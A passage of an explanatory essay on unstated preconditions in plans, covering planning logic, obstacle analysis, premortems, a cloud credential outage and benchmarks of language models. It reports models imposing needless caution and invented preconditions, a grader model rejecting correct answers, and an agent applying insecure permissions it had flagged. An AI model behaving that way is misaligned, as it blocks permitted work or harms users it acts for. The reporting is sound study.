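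The 1996 paper calls a failure miraculous when no known cause explains it. It notes that such failures can appear and disappear even when the situation seems unchanged, because the planner's knowledge is incomplete. A planner can reasonably retry after a miraculous failure, but it should report the failure as unexplained.

Before retrying, a planner also needs to know what the failed attempt did. Kvarnström and Doherty show that formal theories differ on this. In the theories of Lifschitz and of Ginsberg and Smith, a blocked action changes nothing. In McCarthy's 1986 version, whatever the action would normally affect becomes unknown, and everything else stays as it was. McCarthy's treatment is safer for a real plan, but even it can underestimate what changed because, as Kvarnström and Doherty observe, a failed action might set off events that continue after it has ended.

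### Deriving obstacles from constraints

The causal repair requires someone to write down that glue makes a block immovable. Ginsberg and Smith instead try to derive obstacles from general constraints, such as the rule that no two things can be in the same place. Their program ignores the constraint while working out everything the action would change, then checks whether the result violates it. If so, the program treats the action as blocked.

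The same constraint covers what Ginsberg and Smith call a dumbbell, two blocks joined by a rod, which needed one exception after another in the *disabled* rule. Block A is at position 1 and block B at position 2, and the robot tries to move A to position 2. Without the rod, both blocks would end up at position 2, so the constraint blocks the move. With the rod, B moves to position 3 and the constraint holds. If a third block, C, is already at position 3, B and C would end up in the same place, so the constraint blocks the move again. The program can also identify C's position as the cause.

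Some actions create their own obstacle, and Ginsberg and Smith call these self-defeating. In one example, a pulley links A and B so that moving A halfway toward B brings B to the same midpoint. Checking the destination beforehand would find nothing wrong, because the midpoint is still empty. If their program treats the pulley as unbreakable, it concludes that the move fails. If the pulley can break, it concludes that the pulley breaks, A moves and B stays where it is.

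The two outcomes reflect the fact that a constraint specifies which facts cannot hold together, but not which of them will be false. Ginsberg and Smith illustrated this limitation with the potato in the tailpipe. A person therefore has to supply the missing causal knowledge by marking the constraints that can block each action. Any other constraint can only produce side effects.

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, found a different weakness. The method's answers depend on which facts someone has written down, even when the unwritten ones follow from them. In one example, a room has two air ducts and a newspaper covers one of them. A robot puts a television on the other. If the description includes the sentence "the room is not stuffy", the method allows two outcomes: the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper blows off its duct. That sentence follows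 from the rest of the description, so deleting it should make no difference, but the method then allows only the first outcome. Winslett also reported counterexamples to the test for blocked actions. These problems make the particular algorithm unreliable, but they don't undermine the idea of checking a plan against constraints.

### A default for each action

Kvarnström and Doherty give every action its own enabling condition, which is true by default unless a specific rule interferes. In their example, a businessman named Boris picks up a gun at his office, travels to the airport and tries to board a flight. One rule makes boarding impossible for anyone with a gun in his pocket, so picking up the gun prevents Boris from boarding. If he got rid of it, he could board by default again, without any further rule. Another businessman, Dimiter, arrives drunk. The rule about drunkenness only suspends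 the default assumption that he can board, so the logic leaves open whether he does.

An enabling condition fails to hold only where a rule affects it, so there is no anomalous model in which Boris fails to pick up the gun for no reason. The approach also handles actions that overlap in time. These are difficult for Ginsberg and Smith's method because two simultaneous actions can together violate a constraint that neither would violate alone, and it is then unclear which one fails.

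The drawback is that somebody must write a rule for every qualification the program should consider. Kvarnström and Doherty also claim to solve the problem only for planning and prediction, not for reasoning back from an observed failure to its cause.

Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, stays closer to McCarthy, using a formalism that nests one circumscription inside another. Cadoli et al. (2001), in *Complexity of Nested Circumscription and Abnormality Theories*, proved that reasoning in this formalism is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they also identified easier cases.

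### Comparing each step with later defaults

A reviewer can apply the causal idea without formal logic by listing each step's effects, including side effects and effects that are only possible, and then checking which defaults of later steps they could defeat. Those defaults include both the listed assumptions and the general clause that nothing else prevents the step. If two steps may run at the same time, the reviewer should check the effects of each against the defaults of the other.

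A plan with 10 steps has 45 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and a plan with 50 steps has 1,225. The reviewer can state constraints that must hold throughout the plan, such as "every program that uses the storage account has a working key", and look for steps that could break them instead of examining every pair.

Take a short plan that an AI system might propose for replacing a storage key:

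1. Create a new key for the storage account.
2. Give the new key to the web application.
3. Delete the old key.
4. Run the nightly backup, which copies the database to the storage account.
5. Delete the previous night's backup.

Every step looks possible when the plan is written. The backup ran last night, and the planner knows of nothing that would prevent it tonight. But the backup program has its own copy of the old key, so step 3 takes away its access. If step 4 then fails without stopping the plan, step 5 deletes the most recent good backup.

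The constraint alone does not determine which step fails, so the reviewer has to find out how this storage service behaves. Some services might refuse to delete a key that is in use, in which case step 3 fails and the backup runs.

Running the backup before step 3 would save tonight's copy but not tomorrow's, because the backup program would still lack access tomorrow. A better repair is to give the backup program the new key too, and confirm that it is using that key before deleting the old one. Step 5 should also depend on evidence that the new backup is complete. The plan itself then gives the backup program access, so that access no longer belongs on the assumption list.

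An outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows why the confirmation is worth the effort. In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones (2025) describes how engineers replaced the credentials that the front end of R2, the company's storage service, uses to reach the underlying storage. Their procedure correctly called for creating new credentials, installing them, and then removing the old ones. At 20:19 they ran the installation commands but left out the option that specifies the production system, so the new credentials went to a different copy of the front end. At 20:37 they deleted the old credentials, which production was still using.

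The deletion took time to spread, so service did not begin to degrade until 21:38. Over the next 67 minutes, all writes to R2 failed, along with about 35% of reads. The installation had not had its usual effect, but the engineers believed it had worked. At 22:30 they installed another new set of credentials, again without the option, and the service did not recover. They found the mistake six minutes later in the production system's release history.

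Comparing each step with the defaults that later steps rely on would have shown that the deletion was safe only if the installation had worked, and that no step confirmed this beforehand. It would not have revealed the missing option, which was not in the written procedure. Cloudflare now requires staff to confirm from the storage logs that the new credentials are in use before deleting the old ones.

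After the repair, the backup plan still depends on one assumption, that no program other than the web application and the backup uses the old key. The planner can check the storage account's access logs for other programs that use it, but a month of logs could miss one that runs only at the end of each quarter.

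## Finding conditions through analysis and past runs

A reviewer who compares each step with later defaults will catch the stale storage key only after someone has realized that the backup needs the key. People can look for such conditions by working backward from failure, by comparing records of successful runs, or by showing the plan to someone who did not write it. The first two methods come with proofs, which hold only relative to what somebody already knew or recorded.

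### Working backward from failure

Requirements engineers work out what a software system must achieve before anyone builds it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, observe that the first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. A scientific journal might want every review back within four weeks, but a reviewer can mistake the deadline, or the request can go astray. They call such circumstances obstacles. If G is the goal and Dom is the domain knowledge, meaning facts about the world that hold whatever the software does, then O is an obstacle to G when:

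{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G
{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ⊭ means "does not imply". The first line requires that the obstacle, given the domain knowledge, guarantees failure, which is stricter than everyday usage. A slow network only sometimes ruins a backup, so the analyst has to write "the network is too slow for the copy to finish by 6 a.m." The second line requires that the obstacle can occur. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low, but the alarm is silent during startup. Low pressure while the device is both running and starting up would violate the requirement, but it is not an obstacle if the device can never be in both modes at once.

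To find obstacles, the analyst negates the goal and uses the domain knowledge to work back to possible causes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier show this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. The goal is that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, is available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The design splits the goal into an assumption about the world and a requirement for the software:

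- If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning. (assumption)
- If the wheels are turning, reverse thrust is available. (requirement)

The assumption fails if the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning. According to the domain knowledge, the wheels turn only if they are out, nothing blocks them, and the plane is not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). If any of these conditions is false, the wheels are not turning, so the analyst now has three obstacles.

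The search can stop when the list passes this test:

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

If none of the listed obstacles occurs, the domain knowledge then implies that the goal holds. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call such a list domain-complete. The three runway obstacles don't pass yet, because the domain knowledge covers what turning wheels need but not what is enough to make them turn. They pass once the analyst adds one more fact:

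If the plane is moving on the runway, and its wheels are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning, then they are turning.

Anyone who adds this sentence asserts that nothing else can keep the wheels from turning. Thielscher made the same kind of claim by using "exactly when" in the rule for moving a block. Obstacle analysis therefore moves the qualification problem into the domain knowledge rather than removing it. If a very light touchdown can also keep the wheels from turning, the added sentence is false, but the list still passes the test. The benefit is that the doubtful claim is now a single sentence, which a reviewer can show to someone who knows about landing gear.

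The method would also have revealed the stale key in the backup plan. The goal is for the storage account to hold a complete copy of the database by 6 a.m. The backup fails if the program doesn't start, can't read the database, can't write to the storage account, or runs out of time. The program can't write without a working key, and step 3 of the plan deletes the key it uses. To stop looking for obstacles, the analyst has to claim that a program that starts, reads, writes and finishes on time always leaves a complete copy. Trying to justify that claim can reveal another obstacle. A database engineer might object that the copy will be inconsistent if the web application changes the data halfway through.

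Working backward can go on for a long time. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from narrow goals that a single person, device or program is responsible for, because broad goals produce vague obstacles. For safety and security goals, they want the search for obstacles to be exhaustive. For other goals, they recommend weighing costs and benefits to decide when to stop.

### Comparing successful runs

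If a task has succeeded many times, its records contain evidence about what it needs. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider a planner that must not fail but has no rules for its actions, only records of past successes. Their example is tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and probably cannot make a new plan if the first one goes wrong.

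For each action, their program collects the recorded states in which someone took the action, and keeps the facts that were true in all of them:

pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s, for every recorded state *s* in which someone took action *a*

Here pre(a) is the set of true preconditions, and ⋂ means "what all these states have in common". A fact that was false before a successful run cannot have been necessary. A recorded fact that was true before every successful run might have been necessary, so the program treats it as a precondition.

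Suppose a company records four facts before each nightly backup, and the backup succeeds three times:

| Recorded fact | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Kept as a precondition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup program's key is valid | true | true | true | yes |
| The storage account has enough space | true | true | true | yes |
| The web application is online | true | false | true | no |
| The old server is on | true | true | true | yes |

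Suppose also that the backup needs the key, the space and an open port in the firewall. The method correctly drops the web application, since Tuesday's backup worked without it. It keeps the old server, which has nothing to do with the backup, until a backup succeeds with that server off. The firewall port cannot appear in the result, however many runs the company adds, because nobody records whether it is open.

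Stern and Juba prove that the learned rules are safe, meaning that any action they allow is possible and has the predicted result. Any plan that follows the rules therefore reaches its goal, even if they were learned from a single run. With few records, the planner refuses more tasks but doesn't fail more often.

The proof assumes that the records include every relevant fact, as the firewall port example shows. It also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, and that its preconditions are a list of facts that must all hold. The last assumption fails if the backup program can log in with either a key or a password. If only the key was valid on Monday and only the password on Tuesday, neither fact held on both nights, so the method drops both. The learned rules then allow a backup when neither is valid.

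No fixed number of runs guarantees that the program will learn the exact preconditions. Stern and Juba instead calculate how many runs are enough for the planner to handle most new problems:

m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A| / ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

In this formula, *m* is the number of runs, |A| the number of actions, |X| the number of recorded variables, and *d* the largest number of values a variable can take. With *m* runs, the planner will, with probability at least 1 − δ, solve all but a fraction ε of new solvable problems, provided they come from the same source as the recorded ones. For 10 actions and 20 true-or-false facts, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%, about 4,000 runs are enough. Doubling the number of facts raises this to about 6,700, and doubling the number of actions instead raises it to about 8,200. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary process may need far fewer. They are useful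 mainly for showing that the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts and only slightly faster than the number of actions.

Irrelevant facts that seldom change are the hardest to rule out. If such a fact is true on half of all nights, independently each time, the chance that it is true in all of ten runs is about 1 in 1,000. If it is true on 99% of nights, that chance is 90%, and the chance that it is true in all of a hundred runs is 37%. Qualifications are rare by definition, so their absence is also true in almost every run. In the records of a car that has always started, "the tailpipe is clear" and "the car is blue" look equally necessary. The method is right to keep both, but someone who knows about cars has to tell the reviewer which one matters.

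A planner that follows the learned rules also can't correct them on its own. It will never attempt a backup while the old server is off, so it will never record a successful backup that would remove that condition. A person has to run that test or explain why the server is irrelevant.

Failed runs can help show which conditions are necessary. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) pairs the cautious kind of model with an optimistic one. Plans made with the optimistic model may fail, but if a working plan exists, the model allows for one. Suppose Thursday's backup fails when the key is invalid and everything else on the learned list is true. If the records are complete, a valid key must be necessary. If someone also closed the firewall port that day and the change wasn't recorded, the records would wrongly point to the key. A written assumption list can mark which conditions have caused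 a failure when absent and which have never varied.

### Asking a fresh reader

People who work on a plan for weeks stop noticing their assumptions, and AI agents on long tasks have a similar problem. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using many AI agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. The proof checker Rocq verified the 1.6 million lines of proof, so nobody had to read them, but it could not check whether the agents were proving the right thing. The agents made unstated assumptions about the goal and the constraints, and the researchers found it infeasible to review them all. An agent that made a bad assumption could get stuck without anyone knowing why.

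The researchers responded by starting again with a new agent. When an agent finishes or stalls, it writes a status document. A new agent reads it and the project's notes, then explains to the researchers where the work stands, what the problems are and what it plans to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that this often exposes the assumptions that were blocking a proof.

For difficult designs, they also used agents as reviewers. One agent had spent about two days revising a design and finding new problems with each revision. A second agent read its design documents and failed attempts and soon found deep flaws, and a third found more that the second had missed. The design went back and forth about ten times in a few hours, with something new found each time. The original agent then completed the proofs in about two hours. The project shows that a review that finds no problems is weak evidence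 that none remain, since another reader may still find one. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the fresh readers, because it is a single project with no comparison group.

Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all work in progress was complete and to archive the documents. The agent replied that the proof that the file system survives a crash was not finished. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, instead of the disk as the crash had left it, so it proved nothing about recovery. The project's document already stated this in one of its many bullet points, but the researchers had not read the whole document.

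The assumption had been in writing from the start, but no one noticed it until an agent had to decide whether the work was done. A reviewer can therefore ask a fresh reader for a decision instead of a summary. The question "Should this migration start tonight, and what would make you stop it?" is harder to answer without considering the conditions than a request to describe the plan.

A new reviewer can still pick up assumptions from what it reads. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it hard to get new agents to adopt a new design when the existing code still used the old one. It may help to give one reviewer only the goal, the steps and access to the real system, without the planner's explanations. A new copy of the same model has the same training, so it may miss the same assumptions. A person who operates the system, or a different model, is a better choice for at least one of the reviews.

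### Imagining that the plan has failed

A team can also try to see its plan afresh by imagining that the plan has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein turned this into an exercise called the premortem. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down possible reasons, and the group then collects them one at a time. Like obstacle analysis, the premortem starts from failure, but it relies on what people happen to think of and has no test for whether the list is complete.

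Supporters of the premortem often cite an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), wrote that this kind of thinking improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. The figure therefore measures only the number of reasons, and a longer list of conditions is not necessarily better.

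A later experiment did measure quality. Gallop and colleagues divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. As *The premortem* describes, expert judges scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the scenario. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, explains that this matters because unidentified risks are "implicitly assumed". The experiment is the best evidence for the premortem, although it used only one scenario.

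Other experiments measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) tested 53 students on a plan for changing passwords after a possible security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Lower confidence is appropriate if the plan is weak, but it doesn't show that anyone found the weakness.

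A premortem can also affect which reasons people give. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and it made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

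This bias is partly harmless for an assumption list, because the list is meant for conditions the plan does not bring about. But a team that blames outside events could easily miss a cause like that of the Cloudflare outage, which began when engineers left an option out of their own command. The leader can compensate by asking separately how the team's own steps might go wrong.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a paper by a group of US Energy Department contractors, covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. The premortems took three hours on average and identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 each. Of 425 risks that later reached the projects' official registers, 313 came from premortems. Staff found the other 112 afterwards by going through the project one element at a time, and about the same proportion of these were serious.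 If the teams had stopped after the premortem, they would have missed about a quarter of the risks they eventually registered. Because the premortem always came first, the figures don't show that it works better than the element-by-element review. They also don't show how many risks both methods missed.

The paper also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. This adds a fresh reader to the exercise of imagining failure, and takes only a few hours of one person's time.

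### Repeated and novel tasks

For a repeated task such as the nightly backup, it is natural to start by comparing successful runs, as long as the records describe the conditions before each run as well as the result. Someone who knows the system should then remove clearly irrelevant conditions and look for any that the records leave out. Obstacle analysis helps find these missing conditions. For example, it can trace "the program can't write to the storage account" to the firewall port, even though no record mentions the port. It can also suggest causes of failure that have not yet occurred and so can't appear in any record.

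A novel task, such as moving the customer database to a new server, has no past runs to compare, so the planner should work backward from failure and then give the draft to a fresh reader. A premortem is worth adding when several people know different parts of the system, because one of them may already know about a problem that nobody has asked about. Klein describes a premortem for a military software project in which a previously silent team member revealed that the programs would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

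Many novel plans contain familiar steps. The company may never have moved this database, but it may restore a copy of it every week for testing. The records of those restores can supply conditions for the restore step, such as the disk space it needs. They reveal little about the new server, whose disks, permissions and firewall may all be different. A fact that held in every past restore because the old server never changed needs to be checked again on the new server before anyone relies on it.

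## Asking language models to find unstated conditions

A language model can list conditions for a plan in seconds. A useful list includes the conditions that matter and leaves out the rest. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can find the conditions that matter, and the results differ when they also test whether models can leave out the others.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should the person walk or drive? The person should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

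In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 models chose to walk, usually because the distance was short. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, only five chose to drive every time, and 33 never did. People who answer quickly can also get it wrong. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive.

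The models' reasons show how little a single answer reveals. Perplexity's model Sonar first chose to drive, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In ten later runs it gave the same argument but chose to walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the driver might need to take the car into the car wash, but still chose to walk.

### Removing the condition

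*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the errand to test whether a model responds to the hidden condition or simply favors driving. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home and walking is the better choice. Only a model that responds to the condition switches to walking.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of this kind and named the set CORE-100. In one version of each pair, an unstated condition rules out the tempting action, and in the other the condition doesn't apply. The two versions usually differ by a word or two. For example, one pair changes "couch", which is too heavy for a person to carry, to "lamp", which isn't. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the better action and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Ten models then chose between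 two actions, seven times for each version.

Call the action that the hidden condition demands the cautious action. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses it when the condition applies, and pR the probability that it does so when the condition has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

Suppose a model chooses the cautious action in 90 of 100 cases where the condition applies and in 30 of 100 where it doesn't. Its selectivity is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A model that always chooses the cautious action has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, because its choice doesn't depend on the condition.

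A researcher who scores only the cases where the condition applies gives the first model 90% and the second 100%. Averaged over both kinds of case, the first model is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. The one-sided score is too high by half the difference between the rate of needless caution and the rate of missed conditions. For the first model, those rates are 30% and 10%, so the score is 10 points too high.

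### Results by model and type of condition

The last column of the table covers only presence conditions, which require an object to be at the destination. For example, the car must be at the car wash.

| | Cautious when the condition applies (pA) | Cautious when it doesn't (pR) | Selectivity | pA for presence conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
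| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

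All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a condition that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none, so it would rank first in a test that counted only misses, but it ranks fourth in selectivity because it imposed conditions that weren't there in 18% of trials. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, since the same ratings were used to choose which pairs stayed in the set.

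The models missed conditions far more often when an object had to be present than in the other types of question. Across all ten models, they chose the cautious action in 73% of these trials. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time. The models chose the cautious action in 92% of trials where the means could not do the job, such as carrying a sofa by hand, and in over 99% for each of the other three types: a broken precondition (driving on a flat tire), a service that the place doesn't offer, and a missed step or closing time. Rates of needless caution varied much less across types, from 19% to 28%.

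Only 16 of the 100 pairs involve presence, but the same researchers found a similar pattern with an earlier, larger set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). It has 500 prompts, which models answer in their own words. When a hidden condition applied, 14 models averaged 61.5% on presence conditions and between 82% and 93% on the other types. The two sets aren't fully independent, since the researchers rebuilt CORE-100's scenarios from HOB's.

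A third experiment suggests why presence is difficult. Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read and varied the distance to a car wash, and separately to a coffee shop, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would not affect its car-wash answer. But the preference for walking faded gradually with distance for both errands, and was only weaker for the car wash. Six of the models switched to driving only at some point between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. These six weighed the need for the car against the shortness of the walk.

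The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving at every distance. But it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away, so it took little to make it favor driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different setup, the same model chose to drive once in ten tries.

### The effect of asking for a list

An obvious remedy is to have the model write out the conditions before it decides. Li and colleagues tested this with four models on all 100 pairs, using a prompt that asked each model to "list the necessary conditions that must be true" for the person to reach the goal, and then answer. The changes below are in percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

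| | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | −2.7 | +2.7 (−4.0 to +9.7) |
| DeepSeek R1 | +2.6 | +3.6 | −1.0 (−5.1 to +3.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.4 | +4.9 | −4.4 (−8.7 to −0.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.1 | −1.3 | −1.9 (−6.8 to +3.1) |

No model clearly improved. GPT-5.4 became more cautious in cases where caution was pointless, and its selectivity fell. The interval for that fall excludes zero, but after the researchers corrected for making twelve such comparisons, it could be due to chance. The test provides stronger evidence against a large benefit than for a real harm.

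Without the instruction to list what was necessary, GPT-5.4 missed about 8.4% of the conditions that applied. Nearly all the misses were presence conditions, which it got wrong about half the time, so it had plenty of room to improve. With the instruction it still missed about 8%, and the instruction hardly ever led it to act on the kind of condition it had been missing.

Two details make the test less decisive than it looks. Li and colleagues scored only the model's choice, not its list of conditions, so a model could have written that the car must be at the car wash and still chosen to walk. Their usual format also asks for the choice on the first line of the response. If the test used that format, any visible list came after the choice, and the conditions could affect the choice only through the model's hidden reasoning.

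On HOB, where models could write freely, the same prompt gave mixed results. With it, GPT-5.4 went from answering 65.8% of the 500 items correctly ten times out of ten to 74.8%, and it improved both where hidden conditions applied and where they didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely changed. Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on items with hidden conditions, which the prompt was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. HOB's matched versions often differ in more than the condition, and another model graded the answers, so Li and colleagues could not say why GPT-5.4 did better on HOB than on CORE-100.

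Other prompts did no better on the whole. "Think step by step" made almost no difference. Breaking the goal into steps or resources raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 4.1 points, the only one of the twelve comparisons to remain statistically significant after the correction, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 5.6 points. Another prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, raised DeepSeek R1's needless caution by 31 points without changing how it handled real conditions. That prompt resembles a very small premortem, so running a premortem with a model will probably have some of the same effect.

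### Tests in which every objection is correct

Prompts like these often look much more effective in other studies because every question in those studies contains a real problem. A prompt that makes a model more likely to flag any question therefore improves its score, and the studies don't measure how often the model would flag questions that have no problem.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The researchers also tried telling two models to check first whether the task was feasible, and both scored substantially higher. But the test contains no feasible requests, so it doesn't measure how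 many ordinary tasks the same instruction would lead a model to reject. The researchers also selected requests that made models fail, so the scores don't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by having it set out the situation, task, action and result. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same framework and answered correctly in all 100 trials. Every response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, which is better evidence that the model found the unstated condition than the choice to drive alone. But driving was always the right answer to the question. When the framework was placed in two longer prompts written for a real product, the scores were 0% and 30%. An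 instruction to list assumptions is usually part of a long prompt too, so a company should test it there.

A model that grades other models' work can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers. When the grading instructions mentioned the pair's hidden condition, GPT-5.4 rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where the condition didn't apply. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors. A reviewer who uses a second model to check assumption lists should be careful about giving it a standard catalog of conditions, because it may enforce all of them, even those that don't apply.

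### Conditions that an agent has to look up

The car-wash question requires only common knowledge, but many conditions in a real plan depend on facts that someone has to look up. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios set mostly on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a short request and can inspect the phone's settings and apps before changing anything. It passes only if it meets every requirement, including those the user didn't mention.

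The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, and the weakest model passed 4.9%. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often an agent will fail at ordinary requests.

In one scenario, a user at a theater rehearsal wants visual alerts for calls. The phone is in silent mode, where its light flashes only if a second setting is also on. In 67% of scenarios of this type, agents turned on the flashing light but left the second setting off. They could have found the problem by checking the sound settings. In another scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the iPhone even though the lecture was playing through an Apple TV. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded because it first checked where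 the audio was going.

Giving six models larger reasoning budgets made little difference, changing their scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 points. This fits the failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe, since a model can't learn that the phone is in silent mode by thinking about the request. A reviewer should want to know what an agent inspected before it wrote its list, for the same reason that a default clause should record where the planner looked.

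### Violated and invented conditions

Even a model that is given the right conditions may not follow them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models planning tasks with the requirements of every action written out in plain English. For example, a server can take on more traffic only if it has spare capacity. A formal description that the models never saw determined whether each action was possible.

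The models first wrote complete plans, using six different prompting methods. With every method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose requirements were not met at that point in the plan. The models then worked one action at a time and could inspect the current state. A violated requirement ended about two-thirds of these attempts. The models inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic barely changed the violation rate, probably because the critic read the same history and couldn't inspect the state either.

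One of the six methods, in which the model writes down 6 to 12 constraints before planning, is close to requiring an assumption list. Compared with simply asking for a plan, it raised the success rate of two models, lowered that of one and did not change that of the fourth. With 40 tasks, all of these differences could be due to chance.

The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which the researchers chose because they don't reason at length before answering. Their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. But any planner can state a condition without satisfying it, and models that do reason have done so. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the file permissions the user wanted were insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. In Wu and colleagues'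 test of impossible requests, GPT-5.5 identified the problem but went along with the request in 22% of cases, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did so in 44%.

Wu and colleagues went back to such cases and asked four models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the responses were then correct. A reviewer may therefore get a better answer from a separate, direct question than from the plan, but only if someone already suspects that the condition matters.

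Models also sometimes add preconditions that the rules don't state, and so judge possible actions impossible. Wu and Liu (2025) report this error in *ProRAC*, where they built a system in which a model works through a sequence of actions one at a time, checking the stated preconditions of each and updating its description of the world. GPT-4o-mini made the error most often. To give an invented example, the rules might allow a robot to pick up any block with nothing on top of it, and the model might judge the action impossible because the block isn't on the table. Models also sometimes failed to recognize that all the stated preconditions held, which likewise makes a possible action look impossible.

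Wu and Liu connect these errors to the qualification problem. An extra precondition is wrong in a toy world, where the written preconditions are complete, but in a server room it may be a real condition that everybody else forgot. Only someone who knows the system can tell a mistaken condition from a forgotten one, because they look the same on a list.

### Newer models and longer plans

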